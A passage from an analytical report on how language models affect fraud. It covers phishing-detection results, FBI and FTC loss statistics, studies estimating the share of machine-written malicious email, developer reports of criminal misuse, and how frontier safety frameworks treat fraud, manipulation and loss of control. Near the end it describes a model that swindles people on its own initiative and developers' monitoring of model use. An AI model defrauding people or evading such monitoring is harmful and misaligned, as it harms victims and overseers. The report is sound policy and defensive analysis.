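| Heiding and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 0% (of 18) |
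| Bista and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, ordinary threshold | 94% | 4.0% |
| Bista and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, strict threshold | 88% | 0.8% |
| Litvak | Best combination | 94% | 3.8% |
| Topcuoglu and colleagues | Best model without examples | 92% | 42% |
| Malik and colleagues | Jev | 98% | 38% |

The last column includes genuine messages that the model in the scam benchmark classified as uncertain. Every system in the table catches most harmful messages, so whether a firm could use one depends largely on how many false alarms it raises.

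Heiding and colleagues estimate that leading models can screen 1,000 emails for $3 to $9, and that this may already save more than it costs. But a defender has to screen all the mail. If one email in 100 is phishing, screening costs 30 to 90 cents for each phishing email, while the attacker spent three cents to produce it. The estimate also leaves out the cost of having staff investigate alarms. At a false alarm rate of 4%, 1,000 genuine emails produce 40 alarms, and spending three minutes on each at $20 an hour adds $40.

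Giving the model more context may reduce that burden. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) proposes supplying the recipient's earlier legitimate emails and the reputation of any links. Earlier invoices could be particularly useful against business email compromise, where a perfectly written message may differ from last month's only in the account number.

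## What do incident reports and loss figures show?

If models have made deception much easier, the effect should eventually appear in official fraud figures. In the United States, the longest series for business email compromise comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so 2022 is in effect the last year before chatbots became common. The table combines figures from the FBI's report for 2025 and its *2022 Internet Crime Report*.

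| Year | Losses, all crimes | Business email compromise: complaints | Losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 19,369 | $1.87 billion | $96,000 |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 19,954 | $2.40 billion | $120,000 |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 21,832 | $2.74 billion | $126,000 |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
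| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Losses to business email compromise rose by 47% in the two years before ChatGPT and by 11% in the three years after it. American consumer prices rose by about 10% in those three years, so the losses hardly changed in real terms. The crime's share of all reported losses fell from 27% to 15%.

### Growth before and after ChatGPT

Measured by the average yearly increase in losses reported to the FBI, other kinds of fraud grew much faster, but most of them were growing even faster before chatbots.

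| Crime | 2020 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 57% | 27% |
| Business email compromise | 21% | 4% |
| Investment fraud | 214% | 38% |
| Tech support fraud | 135% | 38% |
| Romance and similar scams | 11% | 8% |
| Government impersonation | 48% | 49% |

The earlier period is a poor guide to what would have happened without models. It began in the first year of the pandemic, when many people moved their shopping and savings online, and it included a cryptocurrency boom. Percentage growth also tends to slow as a total grows. In dollars, investment losses grew slightly faster after 2022 than before, by about $1.8 billion a year compared with about $1.5 billion.

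Government impersonation is the only crime in the table that didn't slow down, and its losses nearly doubled in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also received 40% more reports of government impostors that year, partly because of text messages about overdue road tolls. Scammers send the same short toll notice to a great many people, so using a model to word it probably helps very little.

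The FTC recorded $15.9 billion in reported losses from all fraud in 2025. It describes this as an increase of about 25%, but the increase from its 2024 figure of $12.5 billion is 27%. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so its total overlaps with the FBI's and the two can't be added together.

An FTC official told Congress in March 2026 that reported losses had risen by nearly 430% since 2020, largely because many more people reported losing $100,000 or more (quoted in The Daily Hodl, 2026). That is an average of about 40% a year, and the 2025 increase was smaller. About half of the money lost in 2025 went to investment scams, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Growth in very large losses fits long investment scams better than mass scam emails. Models may well contribute to those investment scams, since workers in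 scam compounds say they use ChatGPT daily, but the scams were already growing quickly without it.

British figures, by contrast, fell for several years. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts losses to "authorised push payment" fraud, in which criminals trick the victim into making a bank transfer. These losses fell 23%, from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, then rose 12% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Criminals in Britain had the same chatbots as criminals elsewhere, but British banks had begun to check whether the name on an account matched the name the payer typed, the kind of check that stopped the fraudulent payment from Baltimore. The fall suggests that changes in banking can outweigh whatever help models gave fraudsters, though it doesn't prove that models were useless to them.

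### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI first published figures for complaints involving AI in its report for 2025, released in April 2026. It counted 22,364 such complaints for the year, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for 71% of the $893 million.

| Crime | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints | Losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
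| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |

The FBI applies the label when a complaint mentions AI, so it misses victims who never suspected that a model wrote the messages. It can also include frauds in which AI wasn't used to deceive anyone. For example, a man who loses his savings to a fake "AI trading robot" will mention AI in his complaint, even if a person wrote every message he received. The FBI doesn't separate these cases, and they could be common in investment fraud, where the AI-related losses are concentrated.

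The bureau notes that AI-related investment losses were $632 million out of a total of more than $8 billion, and takes this small share as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the share would also be small if AI played no part in most of those scams.

The breakdown by crime in the FBI's table also doesn't match its totals. Each complaint has only one crime type, so the AI-related complaints for the separate crimes should add up to 22,364, but they add up to 13,496. The losses are about $95 million short of the stated total. Even if all the missing losses came from business email compromise, AI-related cases would make up only 4% of losses to that crime.

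The average AI-related complaint about business email compromise involved $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all such complaints. This gap does not establish that AI nearly doubles the amount stolen. There were 135 AI-related complaints, so a few very large thefts could produce the difference, and a firm that has lost a lot is more likely to investigate how the criminals did it and find that they used AI.

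beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) covers a report by the Consumer Federation of America, which multiplies the FBI's total by about seven to account for victims who never complain. It says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". That figure is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to rest on the assumption that victims of AI-related fraud fail to complain as often as other victims. The $6.3 billion is already part of the total, because every AI-related complaint also counts towards investment fraud, romance scams or some other crime.

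### How researchers detect emails written by models

Since victims can't tell who or what wrote an email, researchers have studied the emails themselves. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of malicious and unwanted emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. The team came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda.

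Software that detects machine-written text makes two kinds of error. It flags some emails that people wrote and misses some that models wrote. If researchers know how often each happens, they can correct for it. The share of all emails that the software flags is

q = s × t + (1 − s) × f

where s is the true share written by models, t is the share of model-written emails that the software flags, and f is the share of human-written emails that it flags by mistake. Rearranging gives

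s = (q − f) ÷ (t − f)

Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of human-written emails, correctly flags 80% of model-written ones, and flags 12% of this month's attacks. Then the true share of attacks written by models is (12% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 14%.

It is hard to estimate f and t because criminals don't disclose which emails a model wrote. Hao and colleagues estimated f from emails sent before ChatGPT existed, almost all of which people must have written. To estimate t, they generated a varied set of emails with models. They did this for three detectors, and all three showed a steady rise in the share of model-written emails after ChatGPT's release. The most precise detector put that share in April 2025 at at least about 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise.

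Both error rates may have changed since the researchers measured them. In the invented example, if the software now catches only half of the machine-written messages because criminals prompt their models more cleverly, the true share is 22% instead of 14%. If false alarms have risen to 5% because people now write more like chatbots or use software that tidies their grammar, the true share is 9%. Sublime Security, another email security company, cites theoretical work by Sadasivan and colleagues, who argue that detection must get harder as models write more like people. The share measured by a detector that was accurate in 2023 could therefore level off in 2026 while the real share kept rising.

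The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so if polished writing helps an email escape detection, the study undercounts model-written attacks. Spam also includes a lot of unwanted advertising, so the 51% figure doesn't mean that models write half of all phishing.

The gap between spam and business email compromise is too large for most of these problems to explain. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) attributes it to the precision of business email compromise, which typically aims a payment request at a senior person. Other possible reasons are that many of these emails are only a few lines long, which gives a detector little text to analyze, and that a criminal inside a supplier's mailbox can reuse an old invoice email without writing anything new.

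### Estimates from under 5% to over 80%

Other counts disagree wildly, even for the same months.

| Source of the estimate | Emails counted | Period | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam | April 2025 | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise | April 2025 | At least 14% |
| Hoxhunt | Attacks that got past filters | January to November 2025 | Under 5% |
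| Hoxhunt | Attacks that got past filters | December 2025 | 56% |
| Hoxhunt | Phishing attempts | January 2026 | 40% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |

Hoxhunt, the training company whose AI agent competed against human phishing experts, counts phishing emails that its four million users report. In December 2025, the share with signs of AI use rose from 4% to 56%, which Hoxhunt describes as a fourteenfold surge. Half of the world's phishers are unlikely to have started using AI in a single month. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays*, the signs included descriptive comments in an email's HTML, the code that controls its layout. One popular phishing kit with model-written code could leave such comments in a huge number of emails at once. The earlier figure of under 5% may also be far too low, because a criminal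 who pastes three sentences from a chatbot into a plain message would leave no such comments.

The most widely repeated figure is 82.6%. The academic survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) gives it as the share of phishing attacks that "incorporated artificial intelligence". The number and the dates match a report by KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* covers a report in which another security company, Kaseya, cites industry research with a figure of 83%. The EU's cybersecurity agency, in a passage quoted by AutoSPF, writes that AI-supported phishing "reportedly represented more than 80 percent" of social engineering worldwide. All four figures appear to come from one company's estimate. KnowBe4's figure was a share of the phishing emails it had analysed, while the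 EU agency's is a share of all social engineering.

Barracuda, Hoxhunt, KnowBe4 and Kaseya all sell protection against phishing, so alarming figures help their sales, but that alone doesn't make the figures wrong. Hoxhunt reported the low figure for most of 2025 as well as the surge, and the Barracuda study had university researchers and a published method. But when a company doesn't explain how it identified AI use, readers can't tell whether it counted emails that a model wrote or emails that had passed through a spelling checker.

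### Why a share of emails is not uplift

Suppose that models do write 14% of business email compromise. If criminals would have sent the same emails anyway, models saved them time but did not change the number of attacks. If none of that 14% would have happened without models, there are 16% more attacks than there would otherwise have been (100 ÷ 86). The FBI's count of complaints about this crime rose by 13% between 2022 and 2025, which is consistent with either case.

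A similar calculation applies to persuasiveness. If the model-written emails succeed a fifth more often than the emails they replaced, the total number of successful attacks rises by less than 3%, which is too small a change to notice in national figures. An increase of a fifth is near the upper end of the range consistent with the results of the experiment on 9,129 university employees.

The emails' content is more informative than their number. Barracuda reports that model-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Some looked like rewordings of one another, which suggested to the researchers that criminals were testing which version got past filters or drew more clicks. Hao, the lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".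 This suggests that models help people who already write well only modestly. They could help people who write poorly much more, but the study can't establish who sent the emails.

Real criminals also seem to make little use of the automatic personalisation that worked in experiments. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had models grade the spear phishing emails in a sample of 6,000 from an industry archive of reported phishing. Only 8.6% met the standard for personalisation, compared with at least 75% of the emails models wrote from Instagram posts. The definition of spear phishing was loose, since 66% of the sample qualified even though few of those emails were personalised. People may also be less likely to report a well-tailored email. But if most criminals had adopted tools like the one tested in Braunschweig, more of their emails would presumably mention something about the recipient.

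### What developers have found on their own systems

A developer can read what a fraudster asked its model to do, but it rarely learns whether anyone paid. Police and victims can almost never read those requests.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that helped people run romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered several models, with Claude advertised as the one with high emotional intelligence. It could draft warm, fluent replies to victims for scammers who wrote poor English. The user count is good evidence of demand, but the harm is much less certain. Anthropic couldn't link the conversations to money lost, and a scammer who uses the bot every day might have done nearly as well with a translation program and a script.

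In June 2025 OpenAI reported a job scam that probably operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate short recruitment messages in languages including Spanish, Swahili and Haitian Creole. They promised high pay for trivial work, such as liking posts on social media, and later asked the recruits for money. The model's contribution is easier to identify here, because it lets a gang with no Swahili speakers write to people in Kenya. Translation software could also have translated the messages, but it wouldn't have written them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. This ratio compares numbers of uses, so it doesn't show that the model prevents more losses than it causes.

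The third case involves code instead of conversation. On August 18, 2025, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign that tried to steal login details from American organisations. Sublime Security says the attackers used a language model to generate code that disguised the attack. Microsoft didn't observe this directly but inferred it from the code, which was more elaborate and wordy than a person would usually write. Microsoft blocked the campaign, which was small, so the case shows a new way to hide an attack but no known loss.

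Google's reports contain less about fraud. ITPro mentions one about hackers trying to use Google's Gemini model in their attacks. In January 2025, Google concluded that the groups it had observed, most of them working for governments, were working faster but had not yet gained new abilities.

These reports cover only people the companies caught. They leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and they may miss a careful criminal who asks only for polite business emails, since those requests can look like any other customer's. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have more reason to publicize an account they closed than a fraud they missed. The reports can show that criminals use models for a given task, but not how often they do or how much less they would have stolen without the models.

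The FBI's cases, by contrast, record the amount stolen but not who or what wrote the messages. In August 2025, for example, people buying a home wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that appeared to come from their lawyers. The bureau's recovery team found the full sum still on hold in the receiving account, so the exact size of the theft is known.

### The Arup video call

The best-known case of someone using AI to impersonate an executive took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. A finance employee at Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing.

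The employee then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and several other colleagues. No longer doubtful, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

According to the Hong Kong police, the criminals had probably prepared the video in advance from public recordings. The figures on the screen asked the employee to introduce themselves and gave orders, but did not otherwise converse. The call ended abruptly, and the criminals sent further instructions by instant message, email and other calls.

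The Arup fraud began with written messages, which did not convince the employee. A fake video call with cloned voices did, and after that written messages were enough to direct the payments. Nobody has published evidence that a language model wrote any of the messages, and a competent fraudster could have written them without one. The criminals also didn't need a model to keep up a conversation on the call, because they avoided conversation. The case is therefore strong evidence that fake video can overcome an employee's suspicion, but almost no evidence about language models.

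It also doesn't show that video was necessary for a theft on this scale. The intruders at Unatrac took $11 million in 2018, also in 15 payments, using stolen templates and a hijacked mailbox. Hoxhunt reports that fake voice and video made up only a fraction of the threats that reached employees in 2025. But its data consist of emails that users reported, so they would often omit fraudulent video calls.

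### Changes in who reports

The official totals also change for reasons unrelated to criminals' tools. Between 2024 and 2025, complaints to the FBI rose for 22 of the 25 types of crime that it tracked in both years. Complaints about threats of violence more than tripled. Chatbots are unlikely to have caused that increase, but people may have become more willing to complain, or the FBI may have changed how it sorts complaints. Either change could also have inflated the 2025 figures for fraud, including the 16% rise in complaints about business email compromise.

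People aged 60 and over filed 2,856 phishing complaints in 2023 and 48,064 in 2025, about seventeen times as many, while phishing complaints from everyone else fell by half. The most likely explanation is that many more older complainants now give their age, which is optional. If so, neither change is good evidence of how AI has affected phishing.

Most victims never report fraud. The FTC estimates that the true cost of fraud to American consumers in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, almost 16 times what people reported that year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. If the share of losses reported rose from 6% to 7%, the reported total would grow by a sixth even if actual losses stayed the same.

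Industry counts are even more volatile. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) counts attempts at business email compromise that request a wire transfer. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* reports a rise of 136% in three months, and its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* reports a rise of 88%, with the average request up 45% to $61,732. The FBI's yearly count of complaints about the same crime has not changed by more than 16% in any year since 2020. Attempts can surge without a similar surge in successful thefts, but swings this large within a quarter probably also reflect which gangs were active and which customers they targeted.

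Other changes in the criminal market also coincide with the spread of chatbots. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) attributes the growing scale of attacks to rented phishing kits as well as to AI. A criminal who rents a kit gets fake login pages, hosting and often the text. If phishing increased after these kits became popular, a chart of attacks over time couldn't separate the effect of the kits from that of language models.

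### What the figures can rule out

The loss data still limit how large the effect of models can have been. Suppose models multiplied the 2025 losses from business email compromise by some factor. Dividing the actual losses of $3.05 billion by that factor gives what the losses would have been without models. Comparing that figure with the 2022 losses shows how much other causes would have had to change the losses over the same period.

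| Assumed effect of models on losses | Losses in 2025 without models | Change from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | $2.77 billion | 1% higher |
| 1.5 times | $2.03 billion | 26% lower |
| 2 times | $1.52 billion | 44% lower |
| 3 times | $1.02 billion | 63% lower |

Language models are very unlikely to have tripled losses, because better defences or less reporting would have had to cut reported losses by almost two-thirds in three years, at just the right pace to hide the increase. A 10% increase fits the figures easily. A 50% increase is harder to rule out than it seems, because British losses to payment fraud fell by 23% between 2021 and 2024, even though criminals had access to chatbots. If American banks and firms made similar progress, language models could have offset it without an obvious rise in reported losses.

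Loss figures put a much looser limit on how much language models could have contributed to investment fraud. Chatbots can't have started the boom, because losses had already grown almost tenfold between 2020 and 2022. But losses rose by another $5.3 billion by 2025, and the totals don't show how much of that increase would have happened without models that translate, draft replies and keep hundreds of conversations going.

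These limits also apply only to the models criminals had by 2025. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so its first totals covering the much stronger models of 2026 will probably not appear until spring 2027.

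## How do developers and regulators treat fraud when they assess models?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before loss figures could show its effect on fraud. The largest companies have written rules that tie this decision to tests of what the model can do. Of Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, only Meta clearly names fraud as a danger that can hold up a release.

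### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards or a delay in release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI can't release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. A model reaches "Critical" when it creates a new kind of threat, and it also needs safeguards during development.

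OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. An internal safety group reviews the scores, can order deeper tests by experts, and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders make the final decision.

GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for hacking changed how OpenAI developed the model but did not prevent its release. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. When one of the most serious alerts occurs, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)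 confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company released the model the same month.

OpenAI has no threshold for fraud, so none of these steps would have followed if Astra had instead been exceptionally good at romance scams.

### Meta's threshold for scams

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) lists the catastrophic outcomes that the company wants to prevent, including large-scale casualties or significant financial loss "via scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". The 2025 version also included large-scale fraud.

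In Meta's scenario, a model automates much of a scam operation, including choosing victims, inventing characters, winning trust and moving the money. The operation must also be much cheaper or faster than it could be without advanced AI. Meta's two examples of abilities that would make this possible are laundering money through chains of bank and cryptocurrency accounts with hardly any human help, and running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts at once.

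Neither ability has much to do with writing, which fits the evidence that a fraudster who can deceive people still needs somewhere to receive the money. Meta lists mass spear phishing under a different outcome, in which the emails are used to break into an organisation's network.

To test for the fraud outcome, Meta and outside experts study current scams and look for the biggest bottlenecks that AI could remove. Meta then has to create a test for each relevant ability and decide what score would count as high risk. This approach makes sense, but Meta gives no score for fraud and doesn't define "significant financial loss" as a sum of money, so outsiders can't check whether a particular model has reached the high-risk threshold. For hacking, by contrast, Meta considers a model moderate risk or less if it solves under 75% of simple exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each.

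Meta also changed what counts as crossing a threshold and what happens when a model crosses one. In 2025, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta now defines as being an essential controlling factor. The main standard is now whether the model could "substantially contribute", or be a material factor. The change matters a lot for fraud. Gangs already run every kind of scam in Meta's scenario without relying on a model for all of it, so a model could hardly be essential to such a scam but could easily be a material factor.

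The consequences, however, are milder. In the earlier version, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk, and the rule at the high threshold was "Do not release". Meta can now keep developing a model at either level, or release it, if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

It is also unclear how fraud meets Meta's criteria for a catastrophic outcome. The outcome has to be plausible, devastating and impossible to achieve at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's other safety processes cover harms that develop gradually or that people can partly undo. Romance scams develop over weeks, and banks sometimes recover the money. Meta may regard stolen money as lost for good once criminals have laundered it, but it doesn't explain in its framework why it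 included fraud.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. Persuasion was the category closest to fraud, though it covers much more, including political propaganda. OpenAI removed it in April 2025.

OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not meet its new criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI instead relies on its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

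OpenAI's criteria resemble Meta's, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence. The main addition is that the danger must be measurable. But OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if that means only $200 billion, it is about ten times the $20.9 billion in total cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Reported losses to business email compromise would have to grow about 65-fold to reach $200 billion. Meta sets no such threshold, so it has more room to include fraud.

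Deception still appears in OpenAI's framework as part of larger attacks. The company is researching whether models can carry out long operations without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which manipulate people. Its hacking threshold covers automated attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, but a fraudster who persuades a bookkeeper like Dana to change a supplier's bank details may not break into her firm's systems.

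The removal drew criticism. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, which would have committed the company to studying the threat and developing better tests without requiring it to delay any release.

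In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. The changes it described cover hacking, the monitoring of models and their alignment with human intentions, but not fraud or persuasion. The Astra system card shows that OpenAI tests how its models respond to requests for help with fraud, but no threshold depends on the result.

### Manipulation at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

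Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of their conversations, resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

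A model that ran romance scams might fit this description, since it would change what victims believe and do over many conversations, but a model that only wrote one convincing invoice email would not. Whether romance scams qualify depends largely on which situations the company regards as high-stakes and how much harm it considers severe.

Google DeepMind (2026) tests manipulation in experiments on people. It randomly assigns participants to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, or a model without that steering. Researchers measure participants' attitudes before and after, and observe their behaviour. The experiments measure effects on the target against a baseline, but changing someone's attitude in a study is very different from obtaining their savings.

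If a model comes close to the manipulation level, Google DeepMind assesses the danger and prepares a response. If the model reaches the level, the company can release it only after reviewing the remaining risk internally and judging it acceptable. The review must include a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate.

In April 2026 the company also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. So far these cover only weapons, such as chemical and biological ones, and models that might undermine human control, though fraud would seem to fit here more easily than under the thresholds for severe harm. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower thresholds but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

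Anthropic (2026) describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version tied levels of ability to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed the policy substantially. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July and includes risk reports, outside reviews of them and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap".

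Anthropic's closest equivalent to a fraud threshold appears to be its threshold for harmful manipulation, which it has tested with simulated influence campaigns. Its usage policy directly forbids fraud, but that policy governs what customers do with a model, and the usual penalty is losing the account. A capability threshold restricts the developer and applies before anyone has misused the model.

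### Which baseline the companies use

These thresholds measure uplift against a world with little or no generative AI. Google DeepMind compares the harm with a baseline "without generative AI". OpenAI compares it with what people could do using existing tools, and gives those available in 2021 as an example. A new model's uplift over the 2021 baseline includes help that older models already provided to fraudsters.

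The companies can take those older models into account later, when they decide which safeguards a release needs. Google DeepMind reasons that its model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards. If a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own, but only if it announces the change, the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

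Meta uses both baselines. It includes an outcome only if people could not achieve it without general-purpose AI, but its definition of an uplift study gives the control group access to existing AI models. Since uncensored models can already write a decent scam email, the measured uplift from a new model could be almost zero even if models as a group had helped fraudsters a great deal.

### What the law adds

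GovAI describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. These laws may therefore have inherited the companies' focus on catastrophes.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet both the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, the California law requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, which is different from requiring a particular test.

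OpenAI's document covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It doesn't name fraud under any of them. Harmful manipulation includes persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework, but the examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion. A fake invoice doesn't fit that description or the one for large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.

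This is one company's reading of its legal duties, and another developer could read them more broadly. OpenAI defines manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which could describe a romance scam. Its definition of loss of control also includes a model that commits what would be theft if a person did it. A model that swindled people on its own initiative might therefore count as loss of control, but one following a criminal's instructions would not.

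OpenAI sets a lower bar for severe harm here than in its own framework, including a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Even this bar is high for fraud. The theft from Arup, about $25 million, would have to be 40 times as large to reach it. Losses to business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled about $3 billion, but they came from 24,768 complaints. If a gang defrauded thousands of people through one chatbot account, it is unclear whether that would count as one incident or thousands.

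Even where OpenAI covers manipulation, it sets no measurable levels and considers monitoring after release generally more suitable than testing beforehand. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models for fraud directly, but it published the results as research on models that people could already use.

### The case for relying on usage policies and monitoring

Developers have several reasons to keep fraud out of their catastrophic-risk rules. Fraud consists of many separate thefts, so banks, police and developers can respond after the first cases, while a pandemic might leave no such opportunity. Banks can also recover some of the money by freezing transfers in time. Google DeepMind applies similar reasoning to manipulation. It considers the harm slower and believes society can defend itself, so it argues against security measures that would greatly hinder innovation.

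Nearly every new model would exceed a threshold for persuasive writing, because almost any model good enough to sell can write a convincing email. Developers could remove this ability only by making the model worse at ordinary work. Monitoring after release can use evidence that isn't available in tests before release, such as one account courting many people at once.

The companies also want to concentrate on the worst dangers. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that analysts of cyber threats typically start with the worst outcomes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or costly data breaches. This approach is unlikely to lead them to smaller frauds such as false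 invoices. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields instead of focusing only on catastrophes.

### The case for a fraud threshold

A developer makes one decision about releasing a model that thousands of criminals may use, so it makes sense to add up the harm from fraud across all incidents rather than judge each incident separately, as one might for a bomb. If a release added $10 to each of 100 million thefts, the added losses would equal those from a single theft of $1 billion. The FTC estimates that American consumers already lose up to $195.9 billion a year to fraud, so even a small percentage increase would be costly.

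Developers also can't monitor an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer. A bank may be able to reverse an individual theft that the model made easier, but the developer can't reverse the model's release. Even on a company's own service, friendly messages are hard to recognise as fraud, as the failure of the filters in the romance-scam study showed.

The argument about ordinary writing is convincing for phishing emails but weaker for the operation Meta describes. Most honest customers don't need a model that can open thousands of accounts, keep a separate identity for each and move money past banks' controls. A developer could test for those abilities without treating the ability to write well as dangerous. A threshold would also require the company to decide in advance what result is unacceptable, while monitoring lets it wait until people have lost money.

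Open-weight models complicate both positions. If criminals can already download comparable models, one company's threshold may protect few people. A threshold matters most for the first open-weight model with a new capability, because the developer cannot undo its release by monitoring use or changing policy later.

| Body | Document | Threshold for fraud | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, April 2026 | Yes, for large-scale fraud and scams, but with no published score | One for each major bottleneck that AI could remove |
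| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025, revision announced | No | None for fraud |
| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | Not by name; exploratory level for manipulation | Tests of manipulation, including experiments on people |
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Apparently only through harmful manipulation | Simulated influence campaigns in a 2026 system card |
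| EU and California, as OpenAI applies their rules | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | No | None for fraud; mainly monitoring for manipulation |

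## How should the findings affect capability evaluations and release decisions?

A developer with no threshold for fraud still has to decide how to release each new model. It can base that decision on an estimate of the model's marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds to what existing tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk and uses spear phishing as an example. The steps were written for open-weight models, but they also suit hosted models, which people use over the internet without access to the weights.

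### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

The assessor begins by naming a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Suppose a company has finished a new model and wants to know how much it would help a lone fraudster who writes poor English and sends false supplier invoices. The answer wouldn't apply to a gang with hundreds of staff who run romance scams.

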